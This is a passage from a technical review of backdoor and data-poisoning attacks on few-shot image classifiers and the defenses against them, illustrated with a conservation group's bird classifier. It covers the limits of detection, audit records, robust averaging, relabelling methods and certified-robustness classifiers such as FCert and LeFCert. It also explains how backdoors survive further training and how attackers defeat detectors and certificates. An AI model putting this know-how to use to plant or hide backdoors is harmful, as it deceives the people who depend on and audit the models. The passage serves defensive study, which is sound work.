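*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and strongly compresses the input, and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could barely tell these backdoored networks from ones without a backdoor. However,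 this backdoor gives the attacker less control. The attacker can add a secret pattern to any input almost without changing the output, but can't use it to choose the label.

These attackers control the randomness in training, but the last stage of few-shot learning often involves no randomness. A prototype is an average, and a regularised logistic regression has a single best solution. An auditor who has the support set, the encoder and the settings can therefore refit the classifier and compare it with the one the trainer delivered. If the two match, any backdoor must come from the support set or the encoder, and an undetectable one of the kind just described could only be in the encoder.

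*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it in the model, provided the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule. If the rule *f* is linear, for example, then $f(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}) - f(\mathbf{r})$ for any **r**. The user can pick **r** at random, query the model on **x** + **r** and **r**, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither query is likely to contain the trigger. This defense can't yet be used to classify photographs of birds, because no suitable rule is known for them.

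A defender can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a defender who learns from the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, predicts the answer to the new input, and flags that input if the model's answer differs. If the backdoor changes a share ε of ordinary answers and the family of possible models has VC dimension *d*, the defender's lowest achievable error is on the order of *d*ε. For a linear classifier that separates two classes using 768 features, *d* is 769, so the defence works well if the backdoor changes far fewer than one ordinary answer in 769. The guarantee holds only if the trigger is drawn at random from ordinary inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who designs a yellow tag as the trigger.

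### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, even an auditor who can see everything cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the classifier towards "cat". But a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect. ImageNet already contains a natural backdoor, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball".

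Natural backdoors can also cause software that scans finished models to flag clean ones. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of a detection competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and these caused many false alarms.

Small support sets make it harder to tell deliberate poisoning from accident. If all five weka photographs show a bird on sand, the classifier may well treat sand as a sign of a weka. A supplier could have arranged this, or all five photographs could have been taken on one afternoon at the beach. An auditor can establish that the problem exists by testing the classifier on other birds on sand, but the photographs don't show whether anyone intended it. The conservation group needs more varied photographs in either case, so intent matters mainly to anyone who wants to hold the supplier responsible.

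Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give a statistical version of the argument. When the number of possible inputs is unlimited, every detector that doesn't know the attack does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even if the detector has the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. Ordinary image datasets have a finite number of possible images, but the number is so large that its being finite makes no practical difference.

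They also give a limit for an auditor who does know the attack. Suppose that half of all datasets are poisoned, and that each of the *N* examples in a poisoned dataset comes from the attacker with probability γ. Then

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\ \ge\ \tfrac12-\tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. γ*N* is the expected number of poisoned examples. If an average of one photograph in a set of 25 is poisoned, γ*N* is 1, and with a TV of 0.2 the auditor is wrong at least 40% of the time. If the same 4% share is poisoned in a dataset of 50,000, γ*N* is 2,000 and the formula sets no minimum error rate. An auditor can easily inspect every example in a small support set, but the set provides very little statistical evidence of a subtle attack.

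These results rule out a universal detector, but not detectors that assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one whose presence in one more training example most changes the model's answers. They estimated this strength for a small red square in CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset, and a faster approximation detected several standard attacks. Refitting a few-shot classifier thousands of times would take little compute, but the strongest feature in five examples of wekas may be an ordinary trait of the bird rather than a trigger.

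### Records for a few-shot audit

The support set is the most important record, because an auditor can't reconstruct it from the classifier. The classifier averages five photographs of wekas into one prototype, and countless other sets of five would give the same prototype. An auditor with reference photographs may find that the weka prototype is suspiciously close to the keas. That could mean that one of the five birds was a kea or that several of the wekas were unusual, and the auditor can only tell which by looking at the original five photographs.

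The other records are useful mainly in combination with the support set.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Original image files, and the versions that the encoder received | Look for wrong species, repeated patterns, faint changes and pictures that appear only after resizing |
| Labels as supplied, with any later changes | Find out whether an error came from the supplier or the trainer |
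| Source of each photograph | See whether errors cluster around one contributor, and pool that contributor's photographs from several support sets |
| Exact version of the encoder, and how the trainer prepared the images | Compute the same features |
| Fitting method, settings and any random seed | Fit the classifier again and compare it with the delivered one |
| A few photographs with independently verified labels | Match class names to groups of photographs and measure accuracy |

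Sun and colleagues draw a similar lesson from language models, where an audit depended on access to the base version and on knowing where the model came from. The complete file for a few-shot classifier is small, since 25 photographs fit easily on a phone, but privacy or copyright may prevent a trainer from keeping the images. Storing the 25 feature vectors with their labels would still let an auditor run the neighbour and prototype tests and refit the classifier, but not look at the birds or filter the pixels for hidden changes.

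## Correcting a support set: replacing, relabelling, removing and down-weighting

Suppose the conservation group suspects that one of its five "weka" photographs shows a kea. It can replace the photograph, move it to the kea class, delete it, or keep it and give it less weight. These remedies require different knowledge and have different consequences if the suspicion is wrong.

| Remedy | What the group needs | "Weka" photographs afterwards | If the bird was a weka after all |
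|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Another photograph known to show a weka | Five | No harm, apart from the work |
| Relabel | The bird's true species, which must be one of the five | Four, while the kea class has six | The weka class loses a good example and the kea class gains a wrong one |
| Remove | Nothing more | Four | The class loses a fifth of its data for nothing |
| Down-weight | A rule for comparing photographs | Five, with unequal weights | The class average becomes slightly less reliable |

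Relabelling keeps all 25 photographs in use. If a kea and a weka had each other's labels, relabelling them gives both classes five correct photographs again. It can't correct a photograph of a pigeon, which belongs to none of the classes.

The miniImageNet results from Liang and colleagues give a rough idea of when removal is worthwhile. In 5-shot tasks, removing a wrong image from each class gains ProtoNet about 3.7 points, and removing a correct one loses about 2.2. If *q* is the probability that a flagged image really is wrong, removal pays on average when

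$$3.7\,q > 2.2\,(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.37$$

The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.41 for 3-shot tasks and 0.47 for 10-shot tasks.

Human inspection doesn't always reach this threshold. If five of the 25 labels were wrong, an inspector with the same error rates as the experts who inspected CIFAR-10 images would flag 4.6 mislabelled photographs and 1.8 correctly labelled ones on average, so about 72% of the flags would be right. If only one label were wrong, about 30% would be right, and deleting every flagged photograph would do slightly more harm than good. The group would do better to recheck the flagged photographs or replace them.

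### Refitting and further training

After correcting the support set, the trainer should fit the classifier again from the beginning. For a prototype classifier, this takes one line of arithmetic. If $\mathbf{c}$ is the old weka prototype, the new one is

$$\mathbf{c}+\frac{f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}})-f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{old}})}{5}\ \text{ after a replacement,}\qquad \frac{5\mathbf{c}-f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{old}})}{4}\ \text{ after a removal.}$$

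Both results are exactly what the group would have got if it had never used the kea. Refitting a regularised logistic regression is also exact and quick. With MAML, the trainer has to return to the meta-trained starting point θ and repeat the gradient steps on the corrected set.

Liu and colleagues found that training a poisoned classifier a little more on clean photographs did not remove their hidden backdoor, which had succeeded 89.1% of the time on Baseline++. After ten passes through the original, unaltered versions of the support images, the backdoor still worked more than 80% of the time. When they used new images from a different dataset, attack success fell sharply in the first pass but was 77.5% after ten.

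The gradient helps explain why. For an ordinary linear classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights of class *j* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_j}=\sum_i \left(p_{ij}-\mathbb{1}[j=y_i]\right) f(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *j* for photograph *i*. A backdoored classifier already gets most clean photographs right, so the terms in brackets are small and the weights hardly move. Every update is also a combination of the 25 clean feature vectors. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, such updates leave most directions untouched, and any part of the backdoor that lies in those directions stays where it was. (For the cosine scores in Baseline++, this second point is only approximately true.)

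Refitting removes everything the poisoned photographs contributed, but it may not make the trigger harmless. Liu's trigger shifts features so strongly that it could sometimes fool even a clean classifier.

### Averages that resist a bad example

The remaining remedies don't require a decision about any single photograph. Liang and colleagues replaced the mean in ProtoNet with averages that give less weight to examples far from the rest.

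One of these is the spatial median, the point **p** with the smallest total distance to the class's feature vectors $\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_K$. (The mean minimises the total squared distance, which lets distant points pull harder.) No formula gives the median directly, so the method starts from a guess and repeats the update

$$\mathbf{p}\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{h}_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i},\qquad d_i=\sqrt{\lVert\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2+\epsilon^2}$$

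where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each photograph's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the current estimate.

The other approach gives each photograph a score $a_i$, such as its average squared distance to the others in its class with a minus sign, and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(a_j/T)},\qquad \mathbf{c}=\sum_i w_i\mathbf{h}_i$$

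The temperature *T* controls how strongly the weights favour typical photographs. At very high temperatures the result is the ordinary mean, and near zero it is the single most typical photograph.

For example, suppose four wekas and a kea are all labelled "weka", any two wekas are at squared distance 20, and the kea is at squared distance 60 from each weka. Each weka scores −(20 + 20 + 20 + 60)/4 = −30, and the kea scores −60. At *T* = 25, the value used in the main experiments, each weka gets a weight of about 23% and the kea gets 7%. The spatial median would give the kea about 10%, and the ordinary mean 20%.

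Both approaches work only if the correct photographs are the largest group. If two of the five photographs show keas, the similarity weights lower their combined share from 40% to 31%. If three do, the weights raise it from 60% to 69%, which makes the prototype worse. Three wrong photographs would do less damage if each showed a different species, because they wouldn't resemble each other.

The table gives accuracy in 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet. In the last column, all the wrong images under each label come from one other class. The next part describes TraNFS, a trained network.

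| Method | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 40% wrong, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet (mean) | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 47.8% |
| Spatial median | 68.5% | 63.2% | 51.9% | 48.8% |
| Weights from squared distance | 68.3% | 63.0% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Weights from cosine similarity | 68.2% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| TraNFS | 68.5% | 65.1% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| ProtoNet without the wrong examples | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

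The simple averages lose almost no accuracy on clean data, but they gain only about a point when 20% of the labels are wrong, and no more than that when 40% are wrong at random. The bird example is easier for them than real photographs, because with a small encoder and five varied pictures, a correct image is often as far from the others as a wrong one.

A lower temperature rejects more errors but discards more information. With weights from squared distance and *T* = 5, accuracy rose to 53.8% at 40% noise and fell to 67.5% on clean data. At *T* = 1, the method relied on little more than one image per class, and accuracy fell to 44.1% at 40% noise and 56.8% on clean data. A temperature that works well for one task can be bad for another. In 10-shot tasks with 40% of the labels wrong, one version with *T* = 10 scored 54.9%, compared with 59.5% for the plain mean.

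### Training a network to ignore wrong labels

TraNFS, also by Liang and colleagues, learns how to combine the examples. It is a small transformer, a network that uses attention, which computes each output as a weighted mixture of the inputs, with weights that depend on the inputs themselves. The inputs are the 25 feature vectors and five placeholder vectors, one per class, and every vector has a marker added to show its class. The outputs at the placeholders serve as prototypes. The similarity weights compare photographs only within a class, whereas TraNFS processes the whole support set at once and can use the resemblance between a photograph labelled "weka" and the keas.

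Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{query}}+\lambda_c\,\frac1N\sum_{k}\lVert\mathbf{p}_k-\hat{\mathbf{p}}_k\rVert^2+\lambda_b L_{\text{wrong}}$$

$L_{\text{query}}$ is ProtoNet's usual loss on the queries. The middle term brings each prototype $\mathbf{p}_k$ close to $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_k$, the mean of the correctly labelled examples alone. $L_{\text{wrong}}$ trains the network to identify mislabelled support examples. The middle term matters most. With 20% of the labels wrong, removing it lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 60.7%, below that of plain ProtoNet. Removing $L_{\text{wrong}}$ lowered accuracy by less than one point at every noise level.

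The last two losses require knowing which labels are wrong, so the researchers added the errors themselves during meta-training. The network needs these errors to learn to reject examples, because the plain mean already works well when every label is correct. With 40% of the labels wrong, a TraNFS trained only on clean episodes scored 52.9%, about the same as the simple averages, while one trained on a mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% noise scored 56.7%. Too much noise also hurts: a version trained only at 60% noise scored just 50.4% on clean tasks. The same noisy training barely changed ProtoNet's results, because ProtoNet has no component that could learn to ignore an example.

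In the main experiments, TraNFS improved on ProtoNet's accuracy by 2.7 points with 20% of the labels wrong and by 5.2 points with 40% wrong, which is 73% and 47% of the gain from perfect removal. When all the errors under each label came from one class, it recovered 42% of the gain from perfect removal. TraNFS fails in the same direction as the simple averages, though less badly. With three random wrong labels in five, its accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 38.3% for ProtoNet and 56.9% for perfect removal.

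The main work comes before the group has any photographs, when somebody must train the transformer on a large dataset with reliable labels, using the same encoder that the group will use. The experiments used random labelling errors, so they don't show how well TraNFS would work against wrong labels that an attacker had chosen to make it fail.

### Moving examples to the nearest cluster

RNNP, the clustering method from Mazumder and colleagues, needs no training of its own. It pairs each support image with every other image that has the same label and mixes their features, taking 80% from the first and 20% from the second. In a 5-way 5-shot task, this gives 100 extra points. It then pools these with the 25 originals and the query, starts from the ordinary class averages, and runs three rounds of soft k-means. In each round, every point gets a partial membership in each cluster based on its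 distance from the cluster's centre, and the centres move to the new weighted averages.

The extra points have no labels. If each kept the label of the images it came from, their average would equal the old class average and nothing would change, which the researchers confirmed by experiment. Replacing the mixed features with random noise lowered accuracy at the 40% noise level to 58.6%, compared with 65.1% for no correction.

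With 20% of the labels wrong, RNNP raised ProtoNet's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.7% in 5-shot tasks. The gain was larger in 10-shot tasks with 40% of the labels wrong, where accuracy rose from 73.3% to 77.5%. These figures are the best of five runs, which may make the method look better than it is. Liang's group later measured much smaller gains with a weaker encoder.

RNNP assumes that every wrong image belongs to another class in the task. If the task has five bird classes and none of them is pigeons, a pigeon image has no cluster of its own, so the method has to share it among the five. In the later tests, where outliers made up 40% of the images, RNNP scored 57.0% and plain ProtoNet 57.1%.

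### Relabelling from the class names

Niu and Xue (2026), in *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment*, use what CLIP has learned about the class names to relabel suspicious images during prompt tuning. Their method, NA-MVP, tunes two sets of four prompts for each class. One set is meant to match the reliable features of the class and the other to capture misleading ones. The method compares both sets with patches of the image, since only a few regions may be relevant.

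For an image labelled *k*, let $s^c$ and $s^n$ be its similarity to the clean prompts and the noise prompts of that class. The method keeps the label if the clean prompts give class *k* a probability above the threshold

$$\phi=\frac{\exp(s^n/\tau)}{\exp(s^c/\tau)+\exp(s^n/\tau)}$$

where τ is a learned temperature. Otherwise it chooses a new label by optimal transport, which assigns all the images to classes together at the lowest total cost, while giving every class the same share. This prevents one class from absorbing most of the doubtful images.

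Being selective is important. On a dataset of textures with 16 images per class, Niu and Xue compared three versions of the method:

| Version | 25% of labels wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 62.5% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| Relabelling every image | 59.6% | 54.8% | 45.8% |
| Relabelling only suspicious images | 63.1% | 58.5% | 48.6% |

Replacing every label with the model's prediction helped only when three-quarters of the labels were wrong. At lower noise levels, it evidently changed too many correct labels.

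On OxfordPets, with half the labels wrong at random, NA-MVP scored 88.1%, compared with 47.0% for plain prompt tuning and 83.2% for NLPrompt, the earlier method with a more tolerant loss. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP, which scored 85.8% in Wu's experiments, is more informative. NA-MVP beat it by only 2.3 points, but fell below it, to 79.3%, when half the labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated on similar breeds.

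It also did well on Food101N, a dataset of food pictures from the web with naturally occurring errors, scoring 76.1% with four images per class against 70.6% for NLPrompt. Using eight times as many images raised its score by less than a point, so most of its accuracy probably comes from CLIP's pretraining. A group whose encoder separates keas from kakas poorly should expect much less, since the method might replace correct labels with wrong ones.

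Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, start from the idea that an image remains informative even when its label is wrong. In their method, VisPrompt, the contents of each image adjust the tuned prompt before CLIP classifies that image. An attention step first collects relevant information from the image's patches and uses it to propose a changed prompt $\tilde{\mathbf{C}}$. A gate **G**, with values between 0 and 1, then controls how much of the change to accept:

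$$\mathbf{C}'=\mathbf{C}+\mathbf{G}\odot(\tilde{\mathbf{C}}-\mathbf{C})$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. VisPrompt also uses optimal transport to divide the training images into reliable and unreliable groups. It keeps every image and its original label, but applies a more tolerant loss to the unreliable group.

With 16 images per class, VisPrompt scored 89.8% on OxfordPets with half the labels wrong at random, and 79.2% on Food101N. With 75% of the OxfordPets labels wrong, and some wrong labels more common than others, it scored 86.8%, while plain prompt tuning fell to 14.9%. Outside knowledge can therefore correct for a support set in which most labels are wrong, which no average of the support features can do. But the encoder's training has to have covered the subject well. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, VisPrompt scored 30.7% under the same conditions.

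The results with fewer images are also less encouraging. With four EuroSAT images per class, accuracy fell from 72.6% with 12.5% of the labels wrong to 54.6% with half wrong and 24.2% with three-quarters wrong, although Geng and colleagues describe performance as relatively stable as noise increases. With one image per class, accuracy was 43.2% even at the lowest noise level.

### Altered photographs with correct labels

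Most of these remedies offer little protection when an attacker has altered the pixels and left the labels correct. Relabelling makes the support set worse, because it replaces a correct label. VisPrompt relies on the image being more trustworthy than the label, which is not true in such an attack.

The robust averages can still reduce the influence of one altered photograph among five if its features lie far from the rest, but they don't help against a change that affects the whole class. If an attacker shifts the features of all five wekas by the same vector **s**, the distances between them don't change, so the similarity weights stay the same and the prototype moves by exactly **s**, as does the spatial median. The hidden backdoor from Liu and colleagues alters all 25 photographs in roughly this way, so no clean majority remains. The dependable remedy is to replace the whole set with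 photographs from a different source and refit.

Replacement isn't always possible, and a trainer with many photographs may want to keep the good ones. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, clean a dataset by comparing it with a few examples that an expert has already judged, including some confirmed as poisoned. Let $g_j$ be 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a verified clean one. The score of a new image *i* is

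$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j))\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j))}$$

where **z** is an image's feature vector, cos is the cosine similarity, and the sums run over the verified images. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. It fits nothing to the verified examples, so it can't overfit them. The features come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, using the same similarity rule to predict class labels.

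In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the verified set had two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images in total. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. To bring the score to 0.5, the two poisoned examples need ten times the average weight of the clean ones. With a τ of about 13, which Han's group reports for its chosen feature size, their cosine similarity to the image has to be only about 0.18 higher than that of the clean examples.

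Using this small verified set, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three attacks designed to get one known query misclassified. Between a third and a half of the 769 to 995 images it removed were clean, but these made up at most about 1% of the clean data. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from between 95% and 100% to zero. Backdoors were harder to remove. The success rate of the Narcissus backdoor fell from 91% to 13%, and that of the Wicked-Blended backdoor fell only from 94% to 46%.

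SAGE wrongly removed at least six times as many clean images when Han and colleagues chose the verified images at random instead of evenly across the classes.

SAGE has not been tested on few-shot support sets, and verifying 22 photographs would leave the conservation group with only three to check. It suits an auditor who has support sets from hundreds of groups that used the same supplier, where two confirmed poisoned photographs could help clean the rest. Somebody must first confirm those two, though, and the experts in the CIFAR-10 study missed most images altered only in their pixels. The method also relies on poisoned images resembling each other. Liu's backdoor shifts the target class towards the trigger and the other classes away from it, so two poisoned wekas might be little help in identifying a poisoned kea.

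## Classifiers with a proven tolerance for poisoned examples

The conservation group can sometimes prove that a prediction is safe without finding the bad photographs, by showing that a query would get the label "kea" no matter which two photographs in each class an attacker had altered. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and the largest number of altered examples it covers is the certified poisoning size. The spatial median and similar averages also limit a bad photograph's influence, but they don't provide such a proof.

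### Trimming the distances

FCert, from Wang and colleagues, was the first classifier with a certificate designed for few-shot learning. It works in four steps:

1. Measure the distance in feature space from the query to every support photograph.
2. In each class, drop the *K′* smallest and the *K′* largest distances.
3. Average the distances that remain.
4. Choose the class with the smallest average.

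If $d_1^{(k)}\le\dots\le d_K^{(k)}$ are the sorted distances for class *k*, the trimmed average is

$$R_k=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^{(k)}$$

ProtoNet averages the features of a class's five photographs into one prototype, then measures the distance from the test image to that prototype. FCert measures the distance to each photograph separately, so an altered photograph can change only one of the five distances.

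Suppose an attacker alters *T* photographs to make a class look as distant as possible. The best strategy is to take the *T* photographs nearest to the query and make them as distant as the furthest one. Moving them further gains nothing, because the trimming removes them. The average then covers distances that are *T* places higher in the original order. To make a class look close, the attacker does the reverse. For *T* up to *K′*, the highest and lowest possible averages are

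$$\overline R_k(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^{(k)},\qquad \underline R_k(T)=\frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^{(k)}$$

The prediction is certain if the winning class's highest possible average is still below the lowest possible average of every other class.

For example, suppose the distances are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for class A and 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 for class B. The table gives the worst case for A, then the worst case for B.

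| Altered photographs in each class | *K′* = 1 | *K′* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 and 2.2 | 1.2 and 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 and 2.1 | 1.3 and 2.1 |
| 2 | No upper limit for A | 1.4 and 2.0 |
| 3 | No upper limit for A | No upper limit for A |

Without trimming, a single photograph at distance 10 would raise A's average to 3.0 and change the prediction. With *K′* = 1, trimming removes only one of two altered photographs. If the attacker moves both to distance 10, the average for A is (1.3 + 1.4 + 10)/3, or about 4.2, and B wins. With *K′* = 2, only the middle distance remains, and two altered photographs can't push it past 1.4. An attacker who alters three of the five photographs can set the middle distance to any value.

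*K′* can be at most (*K* − 1)/2, rounded down, because at least one distance must remain. The certificate can therefore cover one altered photograph in a class of three, two in a class of five, four in a class of ten and seven in a class of sixteen. With one or two photographs per class, it covers none.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the certified size is exact for this classifier. An attacker who can produce any features can always force a different prediction or a tie by altering one more photograph than the certificate covers.

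Wang and colleagues found that the largest possible *K′*, which keeps only the middle distance, gave the strongest guarantees and about the same accuracy on clean data as smaller values. Liang's similarity weights, by contrast, did badly when they relied on little more than one image per class. One likely reason for the difference is that CLIP and DINOv2 separate classes much better than Liang's small encoder. FCert also picks the middle photograph separately for each query, so it doesn't depend on one photograph throughout.

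Its behaviour under an actual attack matches the theory. In 15-way 15-shot tasks with bird species and *K′* = 5, accuracy was 98.0% without poison and 94.0% with four altered photographs in each class. It fell to 53.6% with six, one more than the trimming can remove from either end, and to zero with eight, a majority of each class.

### Starting from a set that may already be poisoned

The proof compares a clean support set with every set that an attacker could make from it, but the group has only the set it received. The argument also works in reverse, because if at most two photographs in each class are bad, replacing them with the right ones also changes at most two per class. If the received set gives a query a certified size of two, the clean set would therefore have given that query the same label.

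An attacker can still destroy certificates without changing any predictions. Suppose two of class A's photographs now lie at distance 10, and *K′* is 2. The middle distance is 1.4 and A still wins, but the next distance up is 10, so the group can't rule out that one more altered photograph would change the result. Studies usually compute certificates from clean sets, so their figures show how many predictions would survive an attack. A victim holding the poisoned set may be able to certify fewer.

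The guarantee also covers honest mistakes. With five classes of five examples each, if every label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one class has three or more wrong labels is about 1 in 20,000. If the error rate is 20%, that chance is about 26%. Errors that cluster, such as a beginner's confusion of keas with kakas, would exceed the limit more often.

The reviewers who accepted the FCert paper doubted that poisoning by an attacker is a common or realistic threat in few-shot learning. Photographs can be mislabelled without an attacker, which partly answers their concern.

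### Two in each class or two in all

A certified size of two can be a budget per class or a budget for the whole set. With a budget per class, the attacker may alter two photographs of every species, which is ten of the group's 25. With a budget for the whole set, the attacker may alter only two of the 25. The per-class budget is appropriate when the possible attacker is a contractor who supplied some photographs of each bird, and the whole-set budget when it is a volunteer who sent in two pictures.

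An attacker with a whole-set budget does best to alter only the predicted class and one rival, since changes to other classes don't help. FCert therefore checks every split of the budget between those two classes. The certified size still can't exceed *K′*, because all the altered photographs may be in one class.

In the example with *K′* = 2, the certified size is two under either budget. But many queries have a smaller gap between the two averages. If the attacker can raise one average by 0.2 or lower the other by 0.2, but not both, a gap of 0.3 is enough to guarantee the prediction.

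### Why voting certifies less

Certificates for large datasets usually rely on votes. Partition voting divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes the most common answer. One altered example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to withstand a number of altered examples equal to half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*).

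For the few-shot version, Wang and colleagues split the photographs into as many parts as there were photographs per class. With 25 photographs, this gives five voters, each with about one photograph of each bird. A unanimous vote certifies the prediction against two altered photographs in the whole set, the same as FCert at its best, but a four-to-one vote certifies it against only one. Such votes are common because a voter with one example per class is much less accurate than a classifier with all five. Voting also discards the distances, so a voter's narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

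The guarantee for voting classifiers is even weaker when an attacker can alter a set number of examples in each class. Altering one photograph of each of the five birds can corrupt all five parts, which leaves no guarantee.

Wang and colleagues also tested bagging, in which 1,000 classifiers each learn from a random sample of the support set. In a 5-way 5-shot task, each sample contains five draws from the 25 photographs. The chance that none of the five shows the right species is 0.8⁵, so about a third of the classifiers can't give the right answer even when all the data are clean.

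Another method takes a vote among the query's nearest neighbours, here the five nearest photographs. An attacker who can alter one photograph per class can move one from each of the four wrong classes right next to the query. These get four of the five votes, leaving one for the right class and a five-way tie. FCert avoids this because it averages each class separately.

FCert certified more than each of the other three methods in tests by Wang and colleagues, who attribute this to its better use of the encoder's features. When the poisoning budget applies to the whole set, though, its lead over partition voting can be small. Lai and colleagues tested both on 5-way 10-shot tasks with three altered photographs. They measured certified accuracy, the share of queries with both a correct prediction and a sufficient certificate. On tieredImageNet, FCert scored 70% and partition voting 66%. On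 the CUB bird dataset, both scored 66%. Each figure comes from 50 queries, so the four-point difference on tieredImageNet amounts to two queries.

On large datasets, counting votes can be too pessimistic, because the usual certificate assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a voter's answer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many wrong labels each voter could withstand. On CIFAR-10, their method with ten voters certified 219 wrong labels for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for the usual method with 1,000 voters. The advantage disappeared as each voter's share of the training data became smaller, since one wrong label can change the answer of a voter with few examples. Few-shot voters, with one photograph per class, are an extreme case.

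In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than a set of voting models of the same type, which supports FCert's approach of analysing one simple classifier directly. FCert tolerates two poisoned photographs out of 25 (8%), a much larger share than 219 labels out of 50,000 (0.4%). This is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, because tasks with few classes and a good encoder need few clean examples.

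The certificate from Mohgaonkar and colleagues covers only wrong labels. Under this restriction, even a plain, untrimmed average can be certified, because a genuine photograph with a wrong label can do only limited damage, whereas an altered photograph might have any features. In the example with classes A and B, the most harmful exchange of labels is between the photographs at distances 1.0 and 2.4. It changes the plain averages from 1.2 and 2.2 to 1.48 and 1.92, so A still wins. A second exchange changes them to 1.72 and 1.68, and B wins. The plain average therefore withstands any one exchange but not every pair of exchanges.

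The same kind of calculation can help someone dispute a decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proposes looking for the smallest set of training labels that could have influenced the outcome. If one doubtful label is enough to reverse a prediction, that label is worth checking first.

### Adding the names of the classes

FCert uses only the photographs, although CLIP can also compare the query with the class names. LeFCert, by Lai and colleagues, combines the two. Let $p_i^{(k)}$ be the sorted distances from the query to the photographs of class *k*, let $q_i^{(k)}$ be the sorted distances from those photographs to the class name, and let $\mathbf t_k$ be the name's text vector. The class with the lowest score wins:

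$$R_k=\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'}p_i^{(k)}+\frac{\lambda}{K-2K'}\left(\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'}q_i^{(k)}\right)d(f(\mathbf x),\mathbf t_k)$$

The constant λ controls the influence of the text. An attacker who alters photographs can change both sets of distances, so LeFCert trims both. The last factor, the query's distance from the class name, doesn't depend on the photographs. It often widens the gap between the right class and the others, so the attacker has to move the trimmed sums further to close it.

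Lai and colleagues intend the text to count for more when the photographs match the name well. Their formula for similarities does this, but the distance version used in the proof does the opposite, because its multiplier grows as the photographs move away from the name. The guarantee still holds, since it follows from the formula and not from the reasoning behind it.

The table gives certified accuracy on tieredImageNet in 5-way 10-shot tasks, for different numbers of altered photographs in the whole set. The last two rows show variants that assume a weaker attacker, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

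| Method | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Partition voting | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert-L (tiny changes only) | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| LeFCert-LD (tiny changes only) | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% |

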